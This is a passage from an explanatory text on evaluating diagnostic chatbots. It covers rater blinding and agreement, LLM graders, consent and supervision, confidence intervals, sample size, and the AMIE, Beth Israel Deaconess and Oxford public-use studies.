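Raters who know that a machine wrote an answer may score it lower or higher for that reason. In the AMIE study, both the physicians and AMIE had instructions not to reveal whether they were human, and the specialists rated the two consultations for each scenario in random order without labels. The researchers acknowledge in the supplement that AMIE's style was notably different from the physicians', which limits the blinding. Peter Szolovits, one of the paper's reviewers, thought the researchers had missed a chance to ask the patient actors whether they believed they were talking to a doctor or to AMIE.

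The Boston team checked whether raters could still identify the source of each text after it had removed clues. It cut each pair of differential diagnoses to the same length, because AMIE's tended to be longer. A language model then put all the treatment plans into one template, and researchers audited 270 of the rewritten texts for changes in meaning. The raters guessed the source correctly 59% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 69%), compared with the 50% expected by chance, so the blinding mostly worked, though some clues may have remained. Shortening AMIE's lists may also have hidden an advantage if the extra entries were useful, or a fault if they were distracting.

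### Agreement between raters

Ratings are useful only if different raters would give similar ones. The share of answers on which two raters agree can be a misleadingly high measure of this consistency. Suppose two doctors each judge whether 100 chatbot answers are safe.

| | Doctor B: safe | Doctor B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A: safe** | 80 | 10 |
| **Doctor A: unsafe** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 answers. But doctor A calls 90% of answers safe and doctor B calls 85% safe, so they would often agree even if they never read them. Both would say "safe" by chance in 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of cases, and both would say "unsafe" in 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, which makes 78% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters actually fill:

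κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By a common convention, values above 0.6 count as substantial agreement and those above 0.8 as almost perfect, so 0.32 is poor for a safety judgement. The value is low because, as the table shows, the doctors agreed on only five of the 20 answers that at least one of them called unsafe.

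For ordered categories such as disposition, researchers can use weighted kappa, which gives more weight to a disagreement between "stay at home" and "call an ambulance" than to one between neighbouring levels.

The AMIE study used a different version, Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, regardless of how often raters choose each one. With two categories, chance agreement is 50%, so the doctors in the example above would score (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.70, which counts as substantial agreement. In the supplement, the researchers justify the choice by noting that specialists very often rated AMIE as equal to or better than the physician, which leaves few negative ratings. Cohen's kappa can be very low in that situation even when raters rarely differ, so the choice is defensible, but the study's values are not comparable with Cohen's kappas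 from other studies.

The study's values ranged from 0.51 for eliciting the patient's medication history to 0.91 for explaining clinical information comprehensively. Under this formula, 0.51 corresponds to agreement in about 75% of comparisons and 0.91 to about 95%. The values measure agreement only on whether AMIE did at least as well as the physician, so the specialists could still have differed on how good either was.

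Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they all share. One reviewer of the AMIE paper objected to using specialists to judge generalists, because specialists' patients are much more likely to be seriously ill. Specialists might therefore reward a long list of possible diseases when a family doctor would sensibly wait and see. Generalist raters would have suited the task better.

### Checking automatic graders

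Having three specialists grade each of 159 scenarios is expensive, so many studies use a language model as the grader instead. Researchers should first have people grade a sample of the same answers. Two people rarely agree completely, so the fair test is whether the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. McKinney and colleagues add that the grading model should stay the same throughout the study. It should also come from a different family than the models under test, because models can grade output from their own family much more favorably.

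Tu and colleagues used Med-PaLM 2, another Google model, to decide whether each diagnosis matched the reference. Its grades followed a similar overall pattern to the specialists' ratings. By the specialists' ratings, however, AMIE was significantly more accurate than the physicians at every list length from top-1 to top-10. By the automatic grades, the difference was significant only from top-4 onwards, so those grades alone don't establish that AMIE's first choice was better.

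AMIE itself graded the transcripts on four aspects of conversation quality, guided by examples of human ratings. It matched the specialists' median ranking about as often as individual specialists did. That is encouraging, but AMIE was comparing its own conversations with those of doctors, where a bias toward its own style would distort the results most. It would be safer to report the grader's errors separately for the model's answers and the doctors' answers, because an overall agreement rate can hide a bias toward one side.

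### Outcomes and questionnaires

Researchers should score diagnostic accuracy and disposition separately, and split disposition errors into under-triage (too little care) and over-triage (too much). A chatbot that sent everyone with a sore calf to hospital would never under-triage them, but it would send many of them there unnecessarily.

Before the study starts, researchers need to define what counts as a safety event, such as a supervisor stopping a chat or a patient delaying care on the chatbot's advice. Time can mean the length of the chat or the minutes a doctor spends reading its summary, and a tool that shortens the appointment may still increase the doctor's total working time. Satisfaction is the patient's opinion of the encounter. Trust is harder to measure, because people may report trusting a chatbot and then ignore it. Researchers can record whether participants follow its advice,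 which is most informative when the advice is wrong.

Patients can be pleased with a wrong diagnosis, so their opinions can't replace a measure of accuracy. Opinions still need careful measurement, and most teams use existing questionnaires. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the actor study, reproduces the wording of the first three questionnaires below.

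| Questionnaire | Who answers | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| GMCPQ, the UK General Medical Council's patient questionnaire | Patients or actors | Whether the doctor was polite, listened, put them at ease, explained the condition and involved them in decisions; whether the doctor is honest; whether they would be happy to see the doctor again |
| PACES, from a practical examination of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians | Specialists; patients or actors answer a few items | How well the doctor took the history, explained things, built a differential diagnosis, chose a plan and dealt with the patient's concerns |
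| PCCBP, a checklist of best practice in patient-centred communication | Specialists; patients or actors answer the part on the relationship | Whether the doctor built rapport, gathered and gave information, shared decisions and responded to emotions |
| GAAIS, the General Attitudes towards AI Scale | Patients | How far they agree with positive and negative statements about AI in general |

The GMCPQ gives doctors feedback from their own patients, and it has no item on whether the diagnosis was right. The closest item is about how well the doctor assessed the patient's condition, which Anna could only guess at on the day. PACES does cover whether the differential diagnosis is correct, but only examiners who know the right answer can judge that.

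GAAIS is less closely tied to the consultation, because it measures general attitudes to AI with statements such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting". Schepman and Rodway confirmed statistically, in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, that the items form two groups, one positive and one negative. A change in a patient's score after a chat shows that the patient feels more or less positive about AI, which isn't the same as trusting this chatbot about their own symptoms. The full scale has 20 items, and patients in the Boston study answered it three times. *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2026) offers a ten-item version, tested with 1,406 people in the UK, which would reduce the burden on patients.

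### Consent, supervision and pilots

A wrong diagnosis can do more harm to patients than to actors playing them. A study with patients needs an ethics committee's approval before recruitment starts, and informed consent from participants. The Boston researchers obtained the committee's approval and every patient's written consent. Their invitation described the risks and said that refusing would not affect the patient's care. They paid patients $25 for the chat, and raised this to $50 partway through the study because recruitment was slow.

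The team also preregistered the study on ClinicalTrials.gov, which lets outsiders compare the planned outcomes with the reported ones. They had decided in advance to stop recruiting at 200 consenting patients or 100 completed chats, whichever came first, so nobody could end recruitment early because the results looked good.

A doctor watched every chat live through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. Seven internists took turns after safety training, and their instructions were to interrupt a chat in any of four situations:

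- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the conversation with the AI
- a risk of clinical harm arising from the conversation
- a request from the patient to stop

After the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. This protects patients but slightly changes what the study measures, because patients filled in the satisfaction questionnaire after any corrections. Supervisors never treated the patients they watched or rated the conversations they had supervised.

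A pilot is a small trial run that tests the procedures. The Boston team began with ten patients, then paused as planned to review all the data, including the transcripts. The review led to no changes and didn't reveal a shortage of computing capacity that later made AMIE slow. After 50 chats, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of performance, but the study's overall results average over two models. McKinney and colleagues advise evaluators to lock the model version for this reason. A pilot at full daily volume might have exposed the capacity shortage in time.

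Rating forms also need a pilot test. For the actor study, the researchers revised the instructions until clinicians in the US, India and the UK gave sample dialogues similar ratings.

### Reporting guidelines

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a paper must disclose. They are most useful when researchers are designing a study, because they can still collect whatever the checklist requires. Three guidelines are relevant to these studies, and they apply to different stages of testing.

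TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers research that uses language models, including benchmark tests, and emphasises the exact model, the prompts and how people assessed the output. The Boston team followed it. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small trials of an AI decision aid in live care. It requires details that accuracy studies tend to leave out, such as how users' behaviour changed as they got used to the tool and which safety problems arose. It would also have suited the Boston study. CONSORT-AI (2020) extends the standard checklist for randomised trials. It requires authors to state the version of the AI, the skills its users needed, how people interacted with it, and what the authors learned from its errors.

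A paper can satisfy every checklist item and still describe a study with a poor comparator or an unreliable reference diagnosis, but the checklists make these weaknesses easier to spot.

### What the AMIE study with actors found

AMIE's lists contained the correct diagnosis significantly more often than the physicians' lists at every length from one to ten. The physicians gave 5.36 diagnoses on average and AMIE gave ten, which favoured AMIE in the longer comparisons but did not affect top-1 to top-3 accuracy, because every physician listed at least three. AMIE's lead was clearest in respiratory and internal medicine cases. It was less accurate than the physicians in obstetrics, gynaecology and urology, but there were only 15 such cases and the difference was not significant.

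The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 aspects. The two sides did not differ significantly on the other two, which were recommending in-person care appropriately and not making things up. The actors rated AMIE higher on 25 of 26 aspects. The remaining one, acknowledging mistakes, applied in only 46 cases. The preprint, which used 149 scenarios, reports 28 of 32 for the specialists and 24 of 26 for the actors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed all its authors.

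The main objection is that the physicians were not used to consulting by text chat. Doctors mostly hold remote consultations by phone or video and use text for matters such as repeat prescriptions. These physicians had two practice sessions on the chat system, while Google had trained AMIE on thousands of simulated text consultations. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not represent usual practice, even in telemedicine.

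The objection has less force against the diagnostic result. When the researchers gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' chats, it produced diagnosis lists about as accurate as those from its own chats, and more accurate than the physicians' lists. The physicians had therefore gathered the necessary information by typing, but interpreted it less accurately. This evidence is imperfect because the comparison relied on the automatic grader.

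The objection applies much more strongly to the ratings of empathy and communication, which make up most of the 58. AMIE wrote longer and more structured replies, which may have looked like greater care, and the physicians could not use tone of voice or facial expressions. Video consultations would have been fairer to the physicians, but every actor would then have known which consultation was with a human.

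## What can a study of a hundred patients or fewer show?

The main objection to the actor study is that its physicians could only type. The Boston clinic study avoids this problem because doctors saw their patients in person or by telehealth, as they normally would, and only AMIE worked by text. Its patients also had real complaints, but there were only about a hundred of them, which limits what the results can show.

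### The study at Beth Israel Deaconess

Researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center ran the study from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice with about 40,000 patients. Their version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, with detailed instructions but no extra medical training. The actor study tested a different system, so its accuracy figures do not apply to this one.

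AMIE began each chat by asking about the main complaint, then chose further questions according to the diagnoses it was considering. It summarised what it had understood so that the patient could correct any mistakes, then presented possible diagnoses as topics to raise with the doctor. The patient saw the doctor within five days. AMIE also wrote a management plan covering tests, treatment and follow-up, which the researchers kept to compare with the doctor's own plan. Neither the patient nor the doctor saw AMIE's plan.

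| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Urgent care visits scheduled at the clinic during the study | 1,452 |
| Patients who agreed by phone to take part | 140 |
| Patients who signed the consent form and started a chat | 114 |
| Patients who finished the chat | 100 |
| Patients who also had their planned appointment | 98 |

Fourteen people started but did not finish. Seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, five ran into system failures, and two turned out to have concerns that the study excluded. Two others finished the chat but missed the planned appointment. One had recovered, and the other was outside Massachusetts on the day of her telehealth visit, so state law did not allow the visit. According to their charts, both later saw a doctor and came to no harm.

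These losses explain why the two versions of the study give different sample sizes. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, the March 2026 preprint, gives 100 patients in its abstract because 100 finished the chat, but calculates diagnostic accuracy on 98. The version that *The Lancet* published in October 2026 reports 98 throughout its main results. The diagnostic figures did not change. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* gives the same top-3 accuracy of 75% and a correct first suggestion in more than half of cases.

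The number of supervisors' corrections rose between the preprint and the *Lancet* version. In the preprint, supervisors made remarks to three patients. One remark clarified symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that in the *Lancet* version supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Hits Radio breaks this down into five chats with added information and one with a hallucination (a made-up statement). Neither outlet explains the increase. The researchers may have started counting smaller additions. The published figure is the better one to use.

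No supervisor had to stop a chat, but one doctor later rated a conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious.

Doctors returned questionnaires for 60 of the 98 visits, but in 16 of these they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript. In the remaining 44, doctors found the transcript helpful for preparing in 33 visits (75%) and somewhat unhelpful in four. They thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57% of the 44. Doctors are therefore known to have found the transcript helpful in 33 of all 98 visits.

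Patients' attitudes to AI became more positive after the chat and remained so after the appointment. Most patients would use AMIE again, although fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Without a comparison group, the researchers cannot tell how much of the change came from AMIE rather than from the supervising doctor who talked to each patient afterwards.

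The same gap affects Google's blog post announcing the publication, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The evidence about relationships comes largely from interviews, including some with the ten doctors who saw the most study patients. These doctors described patients who arrived better organised and visits with more time for discussion. Their impressions are useful, but every patient in the study had used AMIE, so there were no visits without it for comparison.

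### The margin around 75%

The correct diagnosis was among AMIE's first three suggestions for 73 of the 98 patients, or 74.5%. Another 98 patients from the same clinic would probably have given a slightly different share, because the mix of easy and hard cases would have been different. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

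For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, a simple formula gives the margin on either side:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The margin of error here is 1.96 × √(0.745 × 0.255 ÷ 98) = 0.086, or about nine percentage points. AMIE's true top-3 accuracy with such patients could plausibly be from about 66% to 83%.

| Position of the correct diagnosis on AMIE's list | Patients out of 98 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
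|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 56% | 46% to 66% |
| Among the first three | 73 | 74.5% | 66% to 83% |
| Among the first seven | 88 | 90% | 84% to 96% |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes four times as many. Cutting it from nine points to about four would take 392 patients, and recruiting them at this clinic's pace would have taken more than two years.

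The margin of error grows quickly when researchers divide the sample. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for the 52 patients whose diagnosis no test had confirmed than for the other 46. That would fit the worry that some doctors had simply adopted its suggestions. Chance could also easily produce this gap, because the margin of error on the difference between groups this small is about 17 points. The difference was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a worrying one.

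The change of model after 50 chats raises the same problem. To check whether it reduced accuracy, the researchers would have to compare two halves of about 49 patients each, again with a margin of about 17 points. The study would probably have missed a ten-point drop in accuracy.

### No safety stops in 98 chats

The simple formula fails when the event being counted never occurs. With zero safety stops in 98 chats, *p* is 0 and the formula gives a margin of 0, which wrongly implies that no chat would ever need stopping.

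It is better to ask which true rates would often produce a run of 98 chats without a stop. If 1% of chats needed one, the chance of such a run would be 0.99^98, or 37%, so it would be unsurprising. If 3% needed one, the chance would be 5%. Statisticians usually use 5% as the cutoff, which gives the rule of three. When an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. The 3 is used because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

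The limit for this study is 3 ÷ 98, or about 3%. At that rate, about 44 chats would have needed a doctor to step in if AMIE had talked to the patients behind all 1,452 urgent visits. A rate of 3% is compatible with the data, although the true rate may well be much lower. Showing that fewer than one chat in a thousand needs stopping would take about 3,000 chats with no stops.

The preprint describes its sample as adequate for measuring safety and feasibility, which is fair for feasibility. For safety, 98 chats can rule out frequent problems, but the dangerous errors that matter most in primary care may occur in far fewer than 3% of chats.

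The rule of three also applies only to patients like those in the sample. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who seemed to need emergency care, and none of the patients in the study were later sent for it. The study therefore had no cases that could test whether AMIE recognises an emergency and sends the patient to hospital, so its result is compatible with any error rate on that task. Anna's clot would have been such a case if a nurse had missed it.

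Patients also knew that a doctor was watching the chats, which the researchers say probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with claims they had found online. Such challenges can change a model's answers. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study cannot show how safe the approach would be without that oversight, because patients spoke to the supervising doctor afterwards. The researchers write in *The Lancet* that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

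### "No significant difference" between AMIE and the doctors

Eight internists, working in panels of three, scored the language model's and the doctors' diagnoses and management plans on five-point scales. The doctors' plans scored significantly higher for practicality (*p* = 0.003) and cost-effectiveness (*p* = 0.004). The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (*p* = 0.6), the appropriateness of the plans (*p* = 0.1) or their safety (*p* = 1.0), and concluded that overall quality was similar.

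A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two sides were equal. A small *p*-value is evidence of a difference, but a large one is not evidence of equality, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. If top-3 accuracy were 75% in each of two groups of 98 patients, the observed difference would be zero, but its margin of error would be about 12 points, so one side could still be noticeably worse than the other.

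The *p*-value of 1.0 for safety is largely a result of how the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and it doesn't prove that the plans were equally safe. Because they tested five qualities, they applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests and caps the result at 1. If the published values are the corrected ones, the original value for safety could have been anything from 0.2 up. The correction also makes real differences harder to detect. The 0.1 for appropriateness would have been about 0.02 before correction, which would have counted as significant if the researchers had tested only that quality.

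To claim that two methods are equal, researchers have to run a different test. Before the study, they choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter to patients, and they then have to show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. A non-inferiority test is the one-sided version and only has to rule out that the new method is worse by more than the margin. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a study of AMIE with simulated patients over several visits, concludes that AMIE's management plans were non-inferior to physicians' plans. This is a stronger kind of claim than "no significant difference", but its strength depends on the margin. For example, a new method whose confidence interval extends to 12 points worse would pass with a margin of 15 points and fail with a margin of five.

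The Boston comparison has other problems that more patients would not solve. The doctors could examine their patients and read their medical records, while AMIE had only the chat, which makes its similar score for diagnosis look impressive. But the doctors' diagnoses were not independent of AMIE's. The doctors had read its suggestions in at least 44 visits, and in another 38 it is unknown whether they had, because they didn't return the questionnaire.

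The blinding was also weaker than the raters' 59% rate of correct guesses suggests. They declined to guess in 16% of cases, so about 70% of the guesses they made were correct.

### How many patients a comparison needs

The researchers chose about 100 patients because the clinic could recruit that many and because earlier AMIE studies were of similar size. This is a normal way to plan a feasibility study, but a study that aims to detect a difference should base its sample size on how large that difference is expected to be.

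Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare two separate groups with expected shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. For proportions of 75% and 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.01, or about 250.

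| True accuracies in the two groups | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|
| 75% and 90% | about 100 |
| 75% and 85% | about 250 |
| 75% and 80% | about 1,100 |
| 75% and 77% | about 7,100 |

With 98 patients in each group, a study would have about a 42% chance of detecting a real improvement in accuracy from 75% to 85%. If it missed the improvement, a careless reader might take the result as evidence that the new tool makes no difference. Crossover designs usually need fewer people, but showing that two accuracies are nearly equal takes more. If a chatbot and doctors both had a true accuracy of 75%, a trial would need nearly 1,200 patients per group to show that the chatbot is no more than five percentage points worse.

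Trials can be much larger than a hundred patients. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review, describes a two-centre trial in China of PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a specialist visit and writes a report for the doctor. The researchers randomised 2,138 people and analysed 2,069. Specialists spent an average of 3.14 minutes with patients who had used PreA without assistance, compared with 4.41 minutes with patients who had not used it. Patients and care partners also rated communication as easier with PreA (3.99 against 3.44 on a five-point scale).

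The trial assigned PreA at random, so these differences are much stronger evidence of an effect than anything in the Boston study. They are not evidence about diagnostic accuracy. The control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so the trial may partly show that doctors work faster with any written history. Each visit took less of the doctor's time but more of the patient's in total, because patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot.

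### Answers that are not independent

All of these formulas assume that observations are independent. User studies often break this assumption, because one person diagnoses several cases or many people diagnose the same case.

Suppose 30 lay participants each read ten vignettes, including Anna's, and 75% of the 300 answers are right. Treating the answers as independent gives a margin of about five points. But someone who gets Anna's case right may simply be careful or well informed, and is then more likely to get the other nine right too. Statisticians measure this tendency with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one person's answers are no more alike than the answers of different people, and 1 if each person is always right or always wrong. The design effect shows how much the correlation inflates the uncertainty:

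design effect = 1 + (answers per person − 1) × ρ

With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 300 answers therefore carry about as much information as 107 independent ones (300 ÷ 2.8), and the margin of error grows from five points to about eight. Adding people would reduce the margin much more than adding vignettes per person.

Clustering by case can be more serious because it is easier to overlook. For example, ChatGPT Health's 52% under-triage rate was based on four vignettes, and most of the errors came from the two about asthma. Running those two another thousand times would estimate very precisely how the chatbot handles them but add almost no information about other emergencies.

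Each patient in the Boston study had one chat, so repeated answers do not affect the accuracy figures, but they could still affect the doctors' scores. The clinic had scheduled 62 of the 100 patients to see attending physicians, and only 11 attending physicians took part, so one doctor with unusually practical plans could raise the average across several cases. The researchers paired the ratings by patient but do not describe adjusting for differences between doctors.

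### Which patients took part

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in sampling patients like those in the study, but not for differences between those patients and others.

The 98 patients made up just under 7% of the clinic's urgent visits during the study. Many of the others were ineligible, and some did not want to take part. People over 60 made more than half of all urgent visits, but only 39% of the participants said they were 50 or older. One likely reason is that the supervision system required a laptop or desktop computer. Another is that people who agree to test a chatbot may already like chatbots. Of the participants, 37% used one several times a week, and 24% had used one for their own health.

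These gaps probably make AMIE look more accurate than it is. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed much longer chats because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories. Such patients may also be harder to diagnose. If AMIE were less accurate with them, its accuracy across the whole clinic would be below 75%, and recruiting another 900 people in the same way would make the estimate more precise but still too high.

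All the patients also came from one academic practice in one city, so the study cannot measure how much results vary between sites. Doctors at another clinic might order fewer tests, which would change the reference diagnoses, or patients there might have less time to type. Alphabet paid for this study too. Tzortziou Brown asked for larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care.

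### Large benchmarks have small margins

DxDirector-7B scored 36.23% on the 22,901 cases of RareArena, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points, about a fourteenth of the margin around AMIE's 75%.

However, the 0.6 points describe the uncertainty in how often the model correctly diagnoses published summaries of rare diseases when another program plays the physician. The share of a clinic's own patients whom the model would diagnose correctly could be 20 points away. AMIE's interval is wide, but it applies to a measure much closer to what a clinic wants to know, which is how often the system lists the right diagnosis for volunteer patients under a doctor's supervision.

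A benchmark's larger size is an advantage for comparing two models on the same task. If the models differ by two points, a clinical trial would need about 7,100 patients in each group to detect the difference, and newer models would have replaced both before it finished. A benchmark can detect the difference in a day, which is enough if someone only needs to know which model does better on written cases.

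### What a small study can reveal

A small study is much better at finding common problems than at ruling out rare ones. The chance of seeing a problem at least once is 1 minus the chance that no participant encounters it.

| Share of users whom a problem affects | Chance of seeing it among 30 users | Chance of seeing it among 98 users |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99% |
| 3% | 60% | 95% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% |
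| 0.1% | 3% | 9% |

A small study can be enough to reveal a serious problem. In a 2025 study of a conversational agent for early dementia assessment, 11 of the agent's 30 interviews ended early. That is 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 54%. The interval is very wide, but even at its lower end, more than one interview in five would end early.

An accuracy score would not show how many patients leave an interview unfinished. Benchmarks can't measure this because their written cases don't stop halfway. A user study can also miss it by reporting accuracy only for completed interviews. That would leave out more than a third of the people, and they may be the ones who most need an assessment, since memory or language problems could make an interview harder to finish.

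In the Boston study, AMIE's first three suggestions included the correct diagnosis for 73 patients, which is 74.5% of the 98 in the analysis but 64% of the 114 who started a chat. The lower figure counts the two missed appointments and every technical failure as misses, so it is a harsh measure of AMIE's medical ability, but it is a reasonable estimate of how often a patient who started a chat got a useful list that the researchers could confirm.

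The researchers also found practical problems by watching and interviewing people. Some patients struggled with the study's login, microphone permissions and screen sharing before they could start typing to AMIE. Study staff had to take transcripts out of one system and email them to the doctors, and they sometimes arrived too late to read. Some doctors who received them in time found this inefficient, because the transcripts came outside their preparation time and they ended up reviewing the same patient twice.

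## What happens when members of the public ask a model about symptoms?

The Boston patients messaged AMIE under a doctor's supervision. Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom do so alone, and some never see a doctor. Two much larger studies from 2026 are closer to this situation. Researchers at Oxford gave 1,298 people written cases and scored the conclusions they reached with or without a chatbot. In Google's study, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms, and Google scored the diagnoses that its model suggested. Chatbots look unhelpful in the Oxford study and impressive in Google's, largely because only the Oxford study scored the conclusions people reached themselves.

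### The Oxford experiment

The Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026), used ten scenarios that three doctors had written from UK clinical guidelines. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider. The study counted any condition on any of the four lists as relevant, so each scenario had a set of acceptable answers instead of a single diagnosis.

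In one scenario, the participant plays a 20-year-old engineering student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema on a Friday night. The reference list of conditions includes bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage), meningitis and cluster headache. The scenario also describes his studies, habits and medical history, so the participant has to work out which details matter. The other scenarios describe a blood clot in the lungs, pneumonia, gallstones, kidney stones, ulcerative colitis, anaemia, tinnitus, hay fever and a common cold.

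The researchers recruited adults across the UK through Prolific, an online panel, between August and October 2024, and paid them £2.25 each. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and the team collected 600 responses per group. After each scenario, participants chose a level of care and named every condition they thought relevant.

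To measure standalone accuracy, the team gave the models the full scenarios and the same two questions, 60 times per scenario.

| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using any of the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

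The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the share who succeed divided by the share who fail, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded (odds of 0.5), about 47% of the control group did (odds of 0.88). The control group also did better, by a factor of 1.57, at naming "red flag" conditions, which are dangerous and should not be missed.

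The groups did not differ significantly on disposition. Across all groups, 43% of choices were right, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on each comparison is about six percentage points, so the study could have missed a small benefit but would very probably have detected a ten-point improvement. In every group, people tended to choose less urgent care than the scenario called for.

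### What people typed

In the chats, the models named a relevant condition 65.7% to 73.2% of the time, depending on the model. This was well below their accuracy when tested alone, but about twice as often as their users did. To investigate, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One user with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Thirty transcripts are a small sample of 1,800 chats, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 71%. But even at the low end, about a third of users would start with an incomplete description, although they have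 the full one in front of them.

The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer but added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. Twice, a model focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the case. In one reply, a model recommended that a participant in the UK call part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

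In the worst example, two people with the headache scenario used the same model, GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency because the messages were very similar. However, only the person who got the correct advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is one of the main signs of a bleed, so its omission may explain part of the difference. The advice to lie down was still bad, because a terrible headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis.

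Some users asked closed questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes. One withheld details to test the model's suggestions against them. Others noticed the model's errors and corrected them, including one who reached the right answer in a kidney stone case after Llama 3 first misinterpreted the symptoms.

Users also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant. Users therefore did only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

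### Exam questions on the same conditions

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark could have predicted these results. They tested the three models on the 236 MedQA questions that mentioned a condition on their reference lists. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's MedQA score with the results of the people who had used that model on that scenario. This gave 30 comparisons for conditions and 30 for disposition.

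The model's exam score was higher than its users' score in all 30 comparisons for conditions and in 26 of the 30 for disposition. In several cases a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly, above the usual pass mark of about 60%, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

Models unsurprisingly score higher on multiple-choice questions with complete information. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, which matters more than the gap between them, because a benchmark that ran 40 points too high for every model could still be useful for ranking. With such a benchmark, a hospital or an app developer could pick the model with the best exam score and expect its users to do best.

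The evidence for this lack of correlation is somewhat weaker than it looks. Pneumonia and anaemia had 40 questions each, but tinnitus had only six, so a single question moves its score by 17 points. Each human score is based on about 60 answers and has a margin of error of around ten points. Random error of this size hides correlations, and so does a narrow range of exam scores. The researchers also matched questions to scenarios by the conditions they mention, so a question could have been about treatment, like the one on antibiotics for a pregnant woman. But none of these problems can produce a gap of 60 points, so an exam score above 80% did not guarantee that users would reach the right answer.

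The team also reran the experiment with language models in place of the participants, and the results predicted those of real people poorly.

### Objections to the Oxford result

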